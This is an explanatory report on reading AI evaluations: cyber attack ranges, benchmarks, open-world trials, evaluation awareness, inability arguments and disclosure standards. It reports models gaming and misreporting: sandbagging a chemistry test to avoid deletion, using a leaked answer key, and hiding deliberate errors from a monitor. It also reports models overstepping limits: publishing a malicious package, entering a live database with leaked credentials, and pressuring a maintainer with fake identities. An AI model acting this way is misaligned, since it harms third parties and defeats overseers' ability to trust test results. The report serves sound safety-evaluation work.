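AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes ten attempts at a 32-step attack by the model whose FreeBSD findings had caused a dispute. The testers told Mythos Preview to attack, gave it network access and allowed 100 million tokens per attempt. It completed all 32 steps in three attempts, which no model had done before, and averaged 22 steps across the ten. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

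Counting steps shows progress that a pass-or-fail score would miss. But the steps aren't equally difficult or harmful, and an attacker who stops after 22 of them hasn't taken over the network. The average is useful for comparing models and seeing whether a larger budget helps, but it isn't a 69% success rate.

The network had no staff watching for intruders and lacked defensive software that companies often run. The test also did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds that the attacker starts with access to the network, so the test leaves out the work of breaking in. All these omissions make the attacker look more capable.

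Even weak defences could matter a great deal over so many steps. Suppose defenders had a 5% chance of detecting and stopping the attacker at each step, independently of the others. The chance of getting through all 32 would be:

0.95³² ≈ 19%

Under that invented assumption, about four-fifths of the otherwise successful attacks would fail. Nobody can calculate the real effect from a test without defenders. It could be smaller, because a model that expected defenders might act more carefully.

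AISI drew a suitably limited conclusion. It wrote that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems once it had network access, but AISI could not "say for sure" whether the model could attack well-defended ones. AISI plans to add active monitoring and defenders' responses to later tests, partly because undefended networks will soon be too easy to show differences between the best models.

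AISI was equally careful in interpreting a failure. Mythos Preview did not complete AISI's second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which includes operational technology (systems that control industrial equipment). But the model got stuck in the ordinary computer network, so the test gave little evidence about its skill at attacking industrial systems.

The failure was soon out of date. Anthropic gave AISI a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six of ten. The increase from three to six on The Last Ones could easily be chance, but no model had completed Cooling Tower before. A reader who knew only the name "Mythos Preview" could have quoted either report correctly and concluded either that the model could complete Cooling Tower or that it couldn't.

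AISI's shorter hacking tasks have the opposite problem, because the best models can complete nearly all of them. AISI uses these tasks to estimate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete 80% of the time. Task length is measured by how long a human expert needs. AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. In November 2025 it estimated that the time horizon was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it estimated every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by a wide margin.

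AISI can't measure the upper limit of what Mythos Preview can do, because only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the model solved all six every time. Without the token limit, success rates would be so high that AISI could not calculate a time horizon. The limit makes it possible to compare models, but it understates what the newest ones can do.

### Why one model scores 98% and 21%

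Results also depend on how fully the task defines success. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., October 2026) gave GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, and the model got the right final answer to 49. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less.

The same model scored about 21% on the Remote Labor Index, according to a table in Anthropic's November 2026 announcement of Claude Fable 5.2. The index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents' work on real paid freelance projects is at least as good as a human professional's. Fable 5.2 scored highest in the table, at 41.3%.

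Both of GPT-6 Astra's scores can be right because the tests measure different things. The physics problems include everything the model needs, and each has a final answer to check. A freelance client may leave many choices open and then judge the whole product, so one unusable part can spoil otherwise good work. The 98% is therefore poor evidence that the model could choose a worthwhile research question or manage a physics project. The 21% also doesn't mean the model's work was useless in the other 79% of projects, because even work slightly worse than the professional's counts as a failure.

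The two kinds of score also go out of date in different ways. When the Remote Labor Index appeared, the best agent succeeded at 2.5% of projects, so it was accurate in October 2025 to say that AI agents fail at 97% of freelance projects. Thirteen months later, the best agent succeeded more than 16 times as often, and anyone still quoting the old figure would be badly wrong.

A far better model could get only one more of the 50 physics problems right, so the test would no longer show progress. Mistakes in the answer key also matter more when scores are near the maximum. Chandra and colleagues first marked several of the model's answers wrong, then found that the errors were in the human solutions.

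### Passing the tests and doing the job

Automated tests check whether code behaves as specified. A project's maintainers also care whether they can understand the code, whether it fits the rest of the software, and whether it will cause trouble later.

For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR asked maintainers of open-source projects to review AI-written changes that had passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers would have rejected about half of them. The tested agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so newer ones may do better. The tested agents also had no chance to revise their work after the review, as a human contributor normally would. The result weakens the claim that a change that passes the tests is ready to use, but it doesn't show that the agents were incapable of producing changes the maintainers would accept.

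People can also disagree about the same work because they compare it with different things. Kapoor and colleagues discuss a compiler (a program that translates source code into computer instructions) that a team of Claude agents wrote for about $20,000. It could compile the Linux kernel. Enthusiasts saw months of expert work done in days, while critics saw a program well below professional standards. Both had a point, since the experiment was strong evidence that agents could work productively for a long time on a well-specified task, but weaker evidence that they could produce software fit for sale.

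The computer that runs a coding test can affect the score. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), Anthropic ran the same model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with different limits on computing resources. Scores under the tightest and most generous limits differed by 6 percentage points. For example, if a program runs out of memory while the agent is testing it, the attempt may fail even though the agent's approach was sound. A model's lead of two or three points over another therefore means little unless the testers gave both the same resources.

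### Open-world evaluations

Kapoor and colleagues propose open-world evaluations as a partial remedy. Testers give an agent one or a few long tasks, usually in a real setting, and closely read the record of its work instead of averaging many automatic scores. They may also help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability they want to test.

In the first trial, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The trial was less about programming than about the bureaucracy around it, such as security certificates, a privacy policy, and Apple's forms and review. The agent used Claude Opus 4.6 in a scaffold called OpenClaw, with its own computer and accounts. It built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later.

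People had to step in five times. Kapoor and colleagues attribute four of the interventions to Apple's rules or a software crash. The agent caused the fifth by losing track of where to find its login details. A benchmark that allowed no help might have recorded the whole attempt as a failure, even though the agent could do nearly all of the job.

The record also revealed details that a pass mark would have hidden. When Apple's form asked for a phone number, the agent invented one instead of asking for help. The testers may have encouraged this by telling it that they would judge it on avoidable requests for human input. But the agent also found, without prompting, a cheaper way to check on Apple's review, which cut its running cost from $35 an hour to $3. Only $25 of the roughly $1,000 total went on building and submitting the app.

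Apple's approval was a crude measure of quality. The published app had a sound switch that did nothing, and its store page had visible formatting errors. Human reviewers aren't necessarily stricter than automated checks, because they look only for what their job requires.

The main drawback of open-world evaluations is that nobody can repeat them exactly. The internet changes, and a later agent may find a published account of the same task. Different groups may also help their agents in different ways. Experts need a lot of time to read the records, which can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, and they may still miss something.

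As in other tests, one success is weak evidence of reliability. Results can also vary more between runs of the same agent than between agents, so these tests are a poor way to rank models.

The App Store trial therefore supports the claim that an agent could publish a simple app with a little help, but not a claim about how often agents succeed. It also doesn't show how they would cope with a rejection, because Apple's reviewers raised no substantial objections. Kapoor and colleagues present the method as a complement to benchmarks, and it is most useful as an early warning of abilities that may soon become common.

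### When models notice the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test, creates another difference between tests and real use. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. It said so in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. A tester who looks only for remarks such as "this seems to be a test" could therefore miss most cases. As with the bug-finding tests, the 80% is hard to interpret without a false alarm rate, in this case the share of real conversations that the model mistook for tests.

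Anthropic has also looked for signs of test recognition inside its models, using a tool that turns their internal activity into written descriptions. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that these descriptions suggested it in about 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems and 16% of a test of destructive coding, compared with under 1% of real conversations on Claude.ai. But coding problems differ from ordinary chats in many ways besides being tests, and Anthropic acknowledges that the tool can produce false descriptions.

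An experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which Vishwarupe and colleagues also describe, gives better evidence that awareness changes behaviour. The model acted covertly more often when the researchers suppressed its reasoning about its situation, and less often when they introduced reasoning about being in an evaluation.

Vishwarupe and colleagues define the evaluation differential as the rate of some behaviour in tests minus its rate in real use:

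evaluation differential = rate in tests − rate in use

They illustrate it with an invented model that schemes, or secretly works against its instructions, in 5% of test runs. Its developer wants to claim that the rate in real use is below 10%. If other evidence suggests that the test lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, the differential is −20, and the rate in real use is 5 − (−20), or 25%. The 5% test result appears to support the developer's claim, although the claim is false.

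To find out whether a model behaves differently when a prompt looks like a test, the tester has to report separate misbehavior rates for test-like and realistic prompts, and make the tasks as similar as possible apart from the signs of a test. A single average can hide the difference. In an even mix of the two kinds, a model that misbehaves on half of each gets the same average as one that always misbehaves on realistic prompts and never on obvious tests. Running the same test more times wouldn't reveal the difference either.

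Claims about what a model *can* do depend less on whether the model knows it is being tested, just as they depend less on phrasing. Kapoor and colleagues told their agent about the evaluation because publishing an app demonstrates the ability whether or not the agent knows about the test. The exception is when a model succeeds without using the ability being tested. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, Opus 4.6 guessed which benchmark it was facing, found the answer key and used it.

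A model can also score below its ability on purpose. O'Brien describes a chemistry test in which researchers left OpenAI's o3 a hidden note that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers but then submitted answers that earned a failing score. The note makes this case artificial, but it shows that a low score can have a cause other than the model's lack of ability or the testers' lack of effort.

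### When the stated environment is wrong

In 2026 several models made the opposite mistake and treated real systems as part of a test. Anthropic reported three such incidents in July after reviewing 141,006 test runs. In September it added a fourth, which its first review had missed. All four happened in hacking exercises built by an outside company, Irregular. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration let them reach it.

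In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve secret data from a fictional company. It reached the real internet and published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside computers installed the package, apparently because security companies were scanning it. One of these computers leaked a company's login details, which the model used to enter that company's live database.

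A report that followed the prompt in describing this as a test without internet access would have been wrong about the environment and would have misled anyone judging how much harm the test could cause.

Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to operational failures because the models kept describing the internet as simulated. It later decided it had relied too heavily on those statements. When it showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident on its own, they judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly done so in only 1% of cases. Part of this gap arises because the copies had to answer a direct question and the original model did not. But even without being asked, the original model described 72% of the results as part of the simulation.

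In AISI's July 2026 incident, by contrast, the testers had deliberately allowed internet access so that the models could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within its limits. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

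The rate of unsanctioned actions depends on which models' runs are counted. Agents took such actions in 10 of 122 runs overall, or 8%, but Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took them in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. The other case was one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 runs. The remaining five models took no unsanctioned actions, but they had only 44 runs between them, so this is weak evidence about any one of them.

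Both organisations then replayed parts of the incidents in offline simulations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, changed the summary of earlier work that Mythos 5 received before it continued. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. With all 16, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person, yet it attacked in every sample. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 samples.

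Anthropic's replay of the PyPI case seems to conflict with this. When its researchers added one line saying that the target was a live computer on the public internet, Mythos 5 never continued by the original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to upload the package. The position of the warning may explain much of the difference. When Anthropic tested a reminder of which systems were in bounds, the model stopped immediately in 90% of runs if the reminder came last, but in only 40% if it came three turns earlier. Järviniemi and colleagues put their information in a summary and then let the model work for up to 50 turns. A test that checks only the model's first response to a warning could therefore make the warning look far more effective than it is.

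The newer models are harder to judge. In Anthropic's simulated version of the hacking task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true this time. Järviniemi and colleagues had no attacks by Claude Opus 5.5 to analyse, which they think may be partly because it more often suspected that its behaviour was being tested.

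The replays excluded GPT-6 Astra because it recognised the simulation too often. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had found that the model attacked more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 in simulated exercises. That comparison is sound for those simulations, but it can't establish how often the model would attack real targets.

Dismissing such attacks because the model knew they were harmless would still be a mistake. Järviniemi and colleagues note that some models describe their surroundings as simulated even in real use, and the July incidents show what can happen when they do. The researchers recommend counting harmful behaviour in a simulation as important evidence, whatever the model says it believes.

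Anthropic's tests before release had not warned of behaviour this severe. They had never included a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of being real or simulated and had no solution within the permitted systems. Anthropic has since added one. AISI now checks that the intended solution works and requires a reason for internet access, and it is introducing monitoring during runs. Checking the connection once at the start is not enough, because Mythos 5 got out with login details that it found during the task. Testers who want to state that a model had no internet access need to record its outgoing connections until the run ends.

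## Arguing from a failed test to "not dangerous"

Before releasing a powerful model, a developer usually has to explain why the model won't help someone cause a disaster. One common explanation is that the model failed tests of the relevant ability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) calls this an inability argument. The alternative is to accept that the model may have the ability and argue that safeguards will prevent harm.

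### From a threat to a decision

An inability argument has five steps, which the biology section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) illustrates:

1. **Threat.** The developer describes how the model could contribute to severe harm, for example by helping an expert design a new pathogen.
2. **Threshold.** It decides how capable a model must be to make that threat serious. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels. At "High", a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. At "Critical", it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or can complete the whole process without human help.
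3. **Tests.** Nobody can safely test the threat itself, so the developer chooses tasks to stand in for it.
4. **Result.** The model scores below a level that the developer has chosen as a warning sign.
5. **Decision.** OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of its own leaders, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership.

GPT-6 Astra stayed below the warning level on all four tests for the Critical threshold, so OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical in biology.

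| What the model had to predict | Warning level | GPT-6 Astra | Version trained not to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well variants of a viral shell package DNA | 0.600 | 0.528 | Not given |
| How mutations affect a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| How well bat coronaviruses enter the cells of various mammals | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Which mutations appear as a bacterial virus evolves (lower is better) | 9.40 | 13.13 | 12.58 |

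The argument can fail at any of the five steps. A developer may overlook the threat that matters, and then no test result will bear on it. Stelling and colleagues graded the published safety frameworks of 12 AI companies and found that most scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks.

A threshold may be too vague to compare with any test score. "Meaningful" help could cover anything from saving a novice an afternoon to replacing a trained colleague. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. These ratings cover only written commitments, so actual practice may be better or worse. Companies can also clarify their thresholds, as Anthropic did for automated AI research in April 2026 after readers pointed out that its definition was unclear.

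The tests have to be tasks that any model capable of the real threat could also do, or a dangerous model might fail them. OpenAI acknowledges that its tests are indirect. One concerns viruses that infect only bacteria, and the coronavirus test introduces no new mutations. OpenAI also names creative ideation as an obstacle to making a new pathogen, but all four tests are about biological design. A model could conceivably give an expert good ideas but be poor at the predictions these tests require.

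Tests can also have hidden faults. In one test, which OpenAI has since retired, the model had to identify which of five proteins would bind to a target. Exactly one did, but the test was not meant to reveal that. Some earlier checkpoints inferred it from a variable name containing "single_true". With that information, random guessing would score 20% on average, but Astra scored 0% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.6%. These scores may therefore reflect the models' assumptions about how many proteins bind as much as their knowledge of biology.

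Refusals can also lower a score. On a set of 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63%, well below the warning level of 80%. OpenAI then counted refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as successes, which raised the score to 90%. The percentages imply 38 correct answers and 16 refusals or incomplete answers. Leaving those 16 out would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. Either correction puts the model above the warning level, while a report that gave only the raw score would have recorded a failure.

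Even a sound test result leaves a company room for judgment in what it decides. OpenAI's framework allows for a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, which is sensible because a single faulty test shouldn't decide the outcome. But Stelling and colleagues point out that this discretion, often granted by phrases like "as appropriate", makes it hard for outsiders to predict a company's decision or check whether it kept its commitments.

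### How much reassurance a failure gives

A simple calculation shows how much a test's thoroughness matters. Suppose there is a 30% chance, before testing, that a model has a dangerous ability. If it does, a thorough test would reveal the ability 90% of the time and a narrow test 40% of the time. A model without the ability always fails both tests.

Imagine 1,000 such models, of which 300 have the ability. The thorough test misses 30 of them, and the 700 models without the ability also fail, so 30 of the 730 failures are dangerous, or about 4%. The narrow test misses 180, so 180 of its 880 failures are dangerous, or about 20%. In general, if p is the chance before the test and s is the chance that the test reveals a real ability:

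chance of danger after a failure = p(1 − s) ÷ (p(1 − s) + 1 − p)

A developer could truthfully write "the model did not pass" in both cases, but the remaining risk is five times as high after the narrow test.

The starting chance matters too, and it tends to rise as models improve:

| Chance before the test | After failing the thorough test | After failing the narrow test |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4% | 20% |
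| 70% | 19% | 58% |

If a developer repeats last year's narrow test on a much stronger model, the same result may therefore be far less reassuring.

Running several narrow tests helps if a dangerous model would fail them for different reasons. With the 30% starting chance, a model that fails two independent narrow tests has a 13% chance of being dangerous, and one that fails five has about a 3% chance. But if all five tests use the same weak scaffold, a model that fails one because of the scaffold will probably fail the others too, and the chance of danger could stay close to 20%.

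Nobody knows the value of s for a real test of dangerous abilities, and experiments with deliberately hidden abilities can give only a rough estimate. The calculation is therefore better for comparing tests than for publishing a risk figure.

OpenAI's cybersecurity results for Astra show how a more demanding test can change the conclusion. The testing company Irregular gave the model 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened (strongly protected) target. The Critical threshold for cybersecurity concerns attacks on hardened systems, so these results alone could have supported a claim that the model fell short of it.

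OpenAI's own experts then had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel, with web access and up to 64 copies of the model working under it. They supervised but gave no technical advice. After 29 hours, the model had a working attack on a version of the browser that lacked some protections, and 12 hours later it had adapted the attack to the official release. It also broke the kernel's protections within 12 hours. OpenAI concluded that the model had reached Critical. The two groups chose different targets and may have used "hardened" differently, so the extra effort may not explain the whole difference in results.

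### Stein-Perlman's critique

In 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes AI Lab Watch, reviewed the safety tests published by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. His main complaint was that the models' results often looked strong, and the companies did not explain why those results still indicated safety.

OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Its o3 model matched or clearly beat human experts on three of four biology tests and did well on the fourth. OpenAI did not explain how it knew that the model was still short of the threshold, or what score would have led it to conclude otherwise. Google DeepMind reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six multiple-choice biology tests but did not compare them with human scores. Anthropic stressed that Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable than Claude Opus 4, but a less capable model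 can still be dangerous.

He found the same gap in cybersecurity. OpenAI argued that its models could not solve enough professional-level hacking challenges, although its Deep Research system had solved 70% of them. OpenAI had not said what share would be enough.

He also argued that weak elicitation made the models look less capable than they were. On part of RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported scores of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for the newer Sonnet 3.7. METR had already got 0.51 from the older model, so the two testers' scores for the same model differed far more than Anthropic's scores for the two models. When Google DeepMind recalculated a score on its only test of AI research ability to allow for several attempts, the score rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72.

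The complaint about missing explanations is the stronger of the two. Stein-Perlman says he cherry-picked his elicitation examples because the companies had published too little for a systematic study. Allowing more attempts also changes what a score measures, so the rise to 0.72 isn't purely a correction. But Anthropic had once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded in any of ten attempts, reasoning that someone could probably improve a 10% success rate considerably.

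Expert-level scores do not prove that a model is dangerous either. People who can answer questions about laboratory work may still fail when they try to do it, and the trial with 153 novices found no significant benefit from AI in completing the work. OpenAI might have had a good reason for its conclusion about o3, but it did not share it, so readers could not assess it.

### What the 2026 reports do differently

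OpenAI no longer offers expert-level biology results as evidence of safety. It treats Astra as High in biology because the model exceeded the warning level on three of four tests, though it notes that laboratory studies might eventually change this classification. It also explains where the warning levels come from. For example, the level for a set of virology questions is 31%, roughly what an expert at the 80th percentile scored. Astra scored 56%. This answers much of Stein-Perlman's complaint.

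The improvement is uneven. In a test of AI research skills, Astra fixed 78% of a set of real bugs that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days. OpenAI writes that this is below its warning level for High, but the accompanying text does not give that level, which leaves readers in much the same position as with the hacking challenges in 2025.

Anthropic now expresses more doubt. In June 2026 it judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, its threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". Stating this doubt is more useful than giving only the verdict, because readers then know not to take it for granted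 that the next model will also fall below the threshold.

The closest thing to a reply came in February 2026, when Anthropic (2026) revised its safety policy and described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so those tests no longer support a strong argument that the risk is low. But Anthropic does not think they make a strong case that the risk is high either. It had supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were ambiguous, partly because stronger models were available by the time the trial ended.

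### Can elicitation set an upper limit?

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model may do in real use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's legal obligations, repeats the point and adds that OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule out that it had.

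AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that tests do give a lower bound "but the whole point is to upper-bound capabilities". The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because to decide on a release, a developer only needs an upper bound on what likely attackers could do with the model under the access it plans to give them. It doesn't need a bound on what the model might do with every tool that anyone will ever invent, which no test can provide.

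*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, explains how testers might set such a limit. The testers play the attacker, with at least as much skill, time and access as a real attacker would have. If they can't get the model to do the dangerous task, a real attacker probably can't either. Redwood calls this stand-in a "bounding adversary". Its example is a team of 100 full-time contractors, who would outnumber the likely pool of lone terrorists and probably be more skilled.

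Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle for misuse by people. They think testers can probably outdo amateurs, but may not match a hostile state, whose abilities are largely secret. They also think current tests are extremely likely to miss important threats or bring out too little of what models can do.

OpenAI tries to match the high end of what attackers would attempt. Its framework calls for the strongest system settings, the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that almost never refuses. Outside attackers normally can't get such a version, so testers have an advantage. But removing refusals can change a model in other ways, and the protein test shows that this version may not always score higher than the ordinary one, so OpenAI's practice of using the better of the two scores is sensible.

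The method is less convincing if a model might hold back on purpose. OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch such behaviour reliably. The experiment shows that if the monitor flags nothing, that is poor evidence that Astra isn't underperforming on purpose. It does not show that Astra would do so without being told to, because Astra was following instructions.

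Redwood Research suggests training the model further on the dangerous task, so that underperforming lowers its reward. This works only if the model also holds back during training. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains on five and tests on the other five. If the model holds back only on one important test task, the training would never penalize it for doing so.

### Margins, new tests and advance commitments

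Testers who match today's attackers can still fall behind next year's. A safety margin allows for this by requiring the model to fall well short of the threshold:

measured score + expected improvement + measurement error < threshold

Suppose the threshold is 60% and a model scores 45%. If better prompts and scaffolds could add 20 points before the next test, attackers might reach 65%, so the developer should treat the model as over the threshold. Even with no measurement error, the model would have to score below 40% to support a claim that it lacks the capability.

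Past gains can help a developer choose the margin. On a scale where 100 roughly matches a human expert, METR's score for Sonnet 3.6 was 30 points higher than Anthropic's. A margin of 10 points would therefore have been far too small.

OpenAI promises "appropriate safety margins" without giving their size. Astra scored 0.528 on the viral-shell test, only 0.072 below the warning level. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 0.529, so the new generation of model brought no gain. That is mildly reassuring, but it is little evidence of how much a specialist with better tools could add.

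Repeating the tests on a schedule allows a smaller margin, because the margin has to cover only the improvement expected before the next round. If better elicitation raises scores by 3 points a month, a developer that tests every six months needs a margin of 18 points for future improvement, and one that tests every two years needs 72. Redwood Research recommends repeating tests as scaffolds and training methods advance, so that a developer can notice a dangerous gain and respond.

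Company schedules come close to this but don't guarantee it. Anthropic plans to publish reports on overall risk every three to six months. OpenAI will decide every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, but need not update them if a model's capabilities have not "materially changed". This exception could leave a report out of date unless OpenAI counts a new scaffold that gets more out of the same model as a material change.

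The easiest remedy is to state before testing which result would change the decision. A template from METR does this for developers whose models are well behind the best. Such a developer may consider a model safe from catastrophic risk if inexpensive tests show a wide safety margin, meaning that the model scores substantially below both human experts and the leading models of a given date, such as early 2024.

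Advance commitments are harder to keep near the threshold. Anthropic found its preset capability levels "far more ambiguous" than it had expected, and in February it separated what it would do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research institute GovAI preferred honesty about such constraints to commitments that a company would not follow in practice, but thought the change's value would depend on how Anthropic carried it out.

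Tests can also become too easy as models improve. The September report on Mythos 5.1 describes a test of online influence campaigns in which a version without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a higher risk level. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared too easy for current models and used simulated people as targets. Both criticisms are fair, but if a low score would have counted as reassurance and a high score counts as inconclusive, the test can never be a reason for more caution. A developer can avoid this by deciding beforehand what it will do if a model scores too high for the test to remain useful, such as adopting the stricter safeguards until it has a better test.

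### Models with public weights

These remedies all work less well once anyone can download a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run it. The developer can no longer withdraw the model, monitor its use or add new safeguards to existing copies. A later test may reveal a danger, but by then attackers will already have the model.

Releasing a model's weights also removes testers' advantages over attackers. Attackers can then train away refusals and specialise the model for their own purpose, which Barnett and Thiergart say puts them in essentially the same position as testers. They note that theft or a leak would have the same effect on a model its developer meant to keep private. OpenAI would therefore include further training in its tests before releasing weights.

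That covers what attackers could do on the day of release. Redwood Research doubts that any team could stand in for the whole research community, which may keep improving the model for years. At the invented rate of 3 points a month, a model that a developer retests every six months needs an 18-point margin, but a public model that stays in use for two years needs a 72-point margin from the start. The threshold is only 60%, so even a score of zero would not be low enough.

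Real progress may slow down well before then, and a weak model may never become dangerous however much people work on it. A developer can still make a reasonable inability argument for a public model far behind those already available for download, since an attacker would gain little by choosing it. But if a model falls just short of a threshold, a failed test before release is a poor reason to expect the model to stay below it.

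## Reporting the conditions: what disclosure standards ask for

Readers can account for a test's narrow conditions only if the tester states them. Nobody outside OpenAI could work out why o3 scored 25% on FrontierMath in December 2024 and 10% four months later, partly because the company had not stated how much computing power it used to get the first score. Since 2025 several groups have written standards that list what testers should disclose.

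### The main standards

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is the most demanding of these standards. It sets out 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of a model's ability to help with chemical or biological weapons, and includes a three-page template for developers to fill in. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies. STREAM doesn't yet cover trials with human participants or attempts to break safeguards, but McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity.

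NIST AI 800-2 covers automated benchmarks on any subject. NIST released a first draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. It still seems to be a draft. Guidance issued in July by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science links to the January version. A NIST list of updates from early December shows no final version, though this is weak evidence because the list doesn't clearly show the January draft either. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports that the draft advises testers to document what each benchmark measures, give a margin of error and avoid claims that go beyond the benchmark's scope. It treats internet access as an especially consequential choice. In November NIST published another draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on measuring how much AI improves what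 people can do, with comments open until 22 February 2027.

Much of the July guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is about what evaluators should keep rather than what they should publish. It recommends that they save full logs of the model's work and of any AI judge's decisions, along with the model version, the company that ran the model, the exact version of the test code and all the settings.

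*What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's contribution to a series by members of the AAIMES Network, applies to evaluations of every kind. It makes openness the default and asks evaluators to declare any conflicts of interest.

Two other proposals fill particular gaps. Staufer and colleagues proposed Audit Cards in 2025 to describe the circumstances of an evaluation. According to McCaslin and colleagues, the cards record what computing power and data the evaluators had and whether anyone independently reviewed the work. Gringras and Salahshoor drew up VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist, after finding that most papers omit basic settings, such as whether a model's reasoning mode was on.

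The table compares the three most general sets of requirements.

| Condition | STREAM | Network's July guidance | Canada's post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Exact version tested | Version, provider and any known details of how the provider runs it | Version, settings and prompts |
| Questions | Number, type, and one example with an answer | What the benchmark measures, and which questions the tester used for tuning | Content, languages, date, and whether the questions are public |
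| Tools and elicitation | Active safeguards and elicitation techniques | Reasoning effort, safeguards, attempts to bypass them, and each change tried | Enough detail to repeat the test or relate it to another use |
| Budget | Number of runs | Number of attempts and reasoning effort | Whether the test represents one attempt or many |
| Environment | No separate criterion | Logs of the model's actions; other documents cover environments for agents | The kind of use that the test represents |
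| Scoring | Marking criteria, who or what applied them, and how far markers agreed | How attempts combine into a score, and a check of AI judges against people | Formula or code, the AI judge's version and prompt, and how far people checked it |
| Baseline | Who the people were and how they scored, or why there is no human baseline | Worth considering, depending on the purpose | How the score compares with other models' scores |
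| Reasoning from result to decision | What result would rule a danger in or out, what would disprove the conclusion, and any notable disagreements | The purpose of the test; interpretation is out of scope | Purpose, limitations and conflicts of interest |

All three are weakest on budget and environment. None has a separate entry for the token budget, although a larger budget raised average scores on FrontierMath by nearly 12 points. This is probably because STREAM and the July guidance deal mainly with questions a model can answer in one reply. A tester who uses either one to test an agent should also report the token and time limits, the network connections, and whether anyone was defending the target.

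STREAM requires the most detail on the last row. A developer has to state what result would count against its conclusion, whether it chose that result in advance, and how long it allowed for interpreting the results before release. The 2025 safety reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were hard to judge because they left out these details.

### Details that a percentage hides

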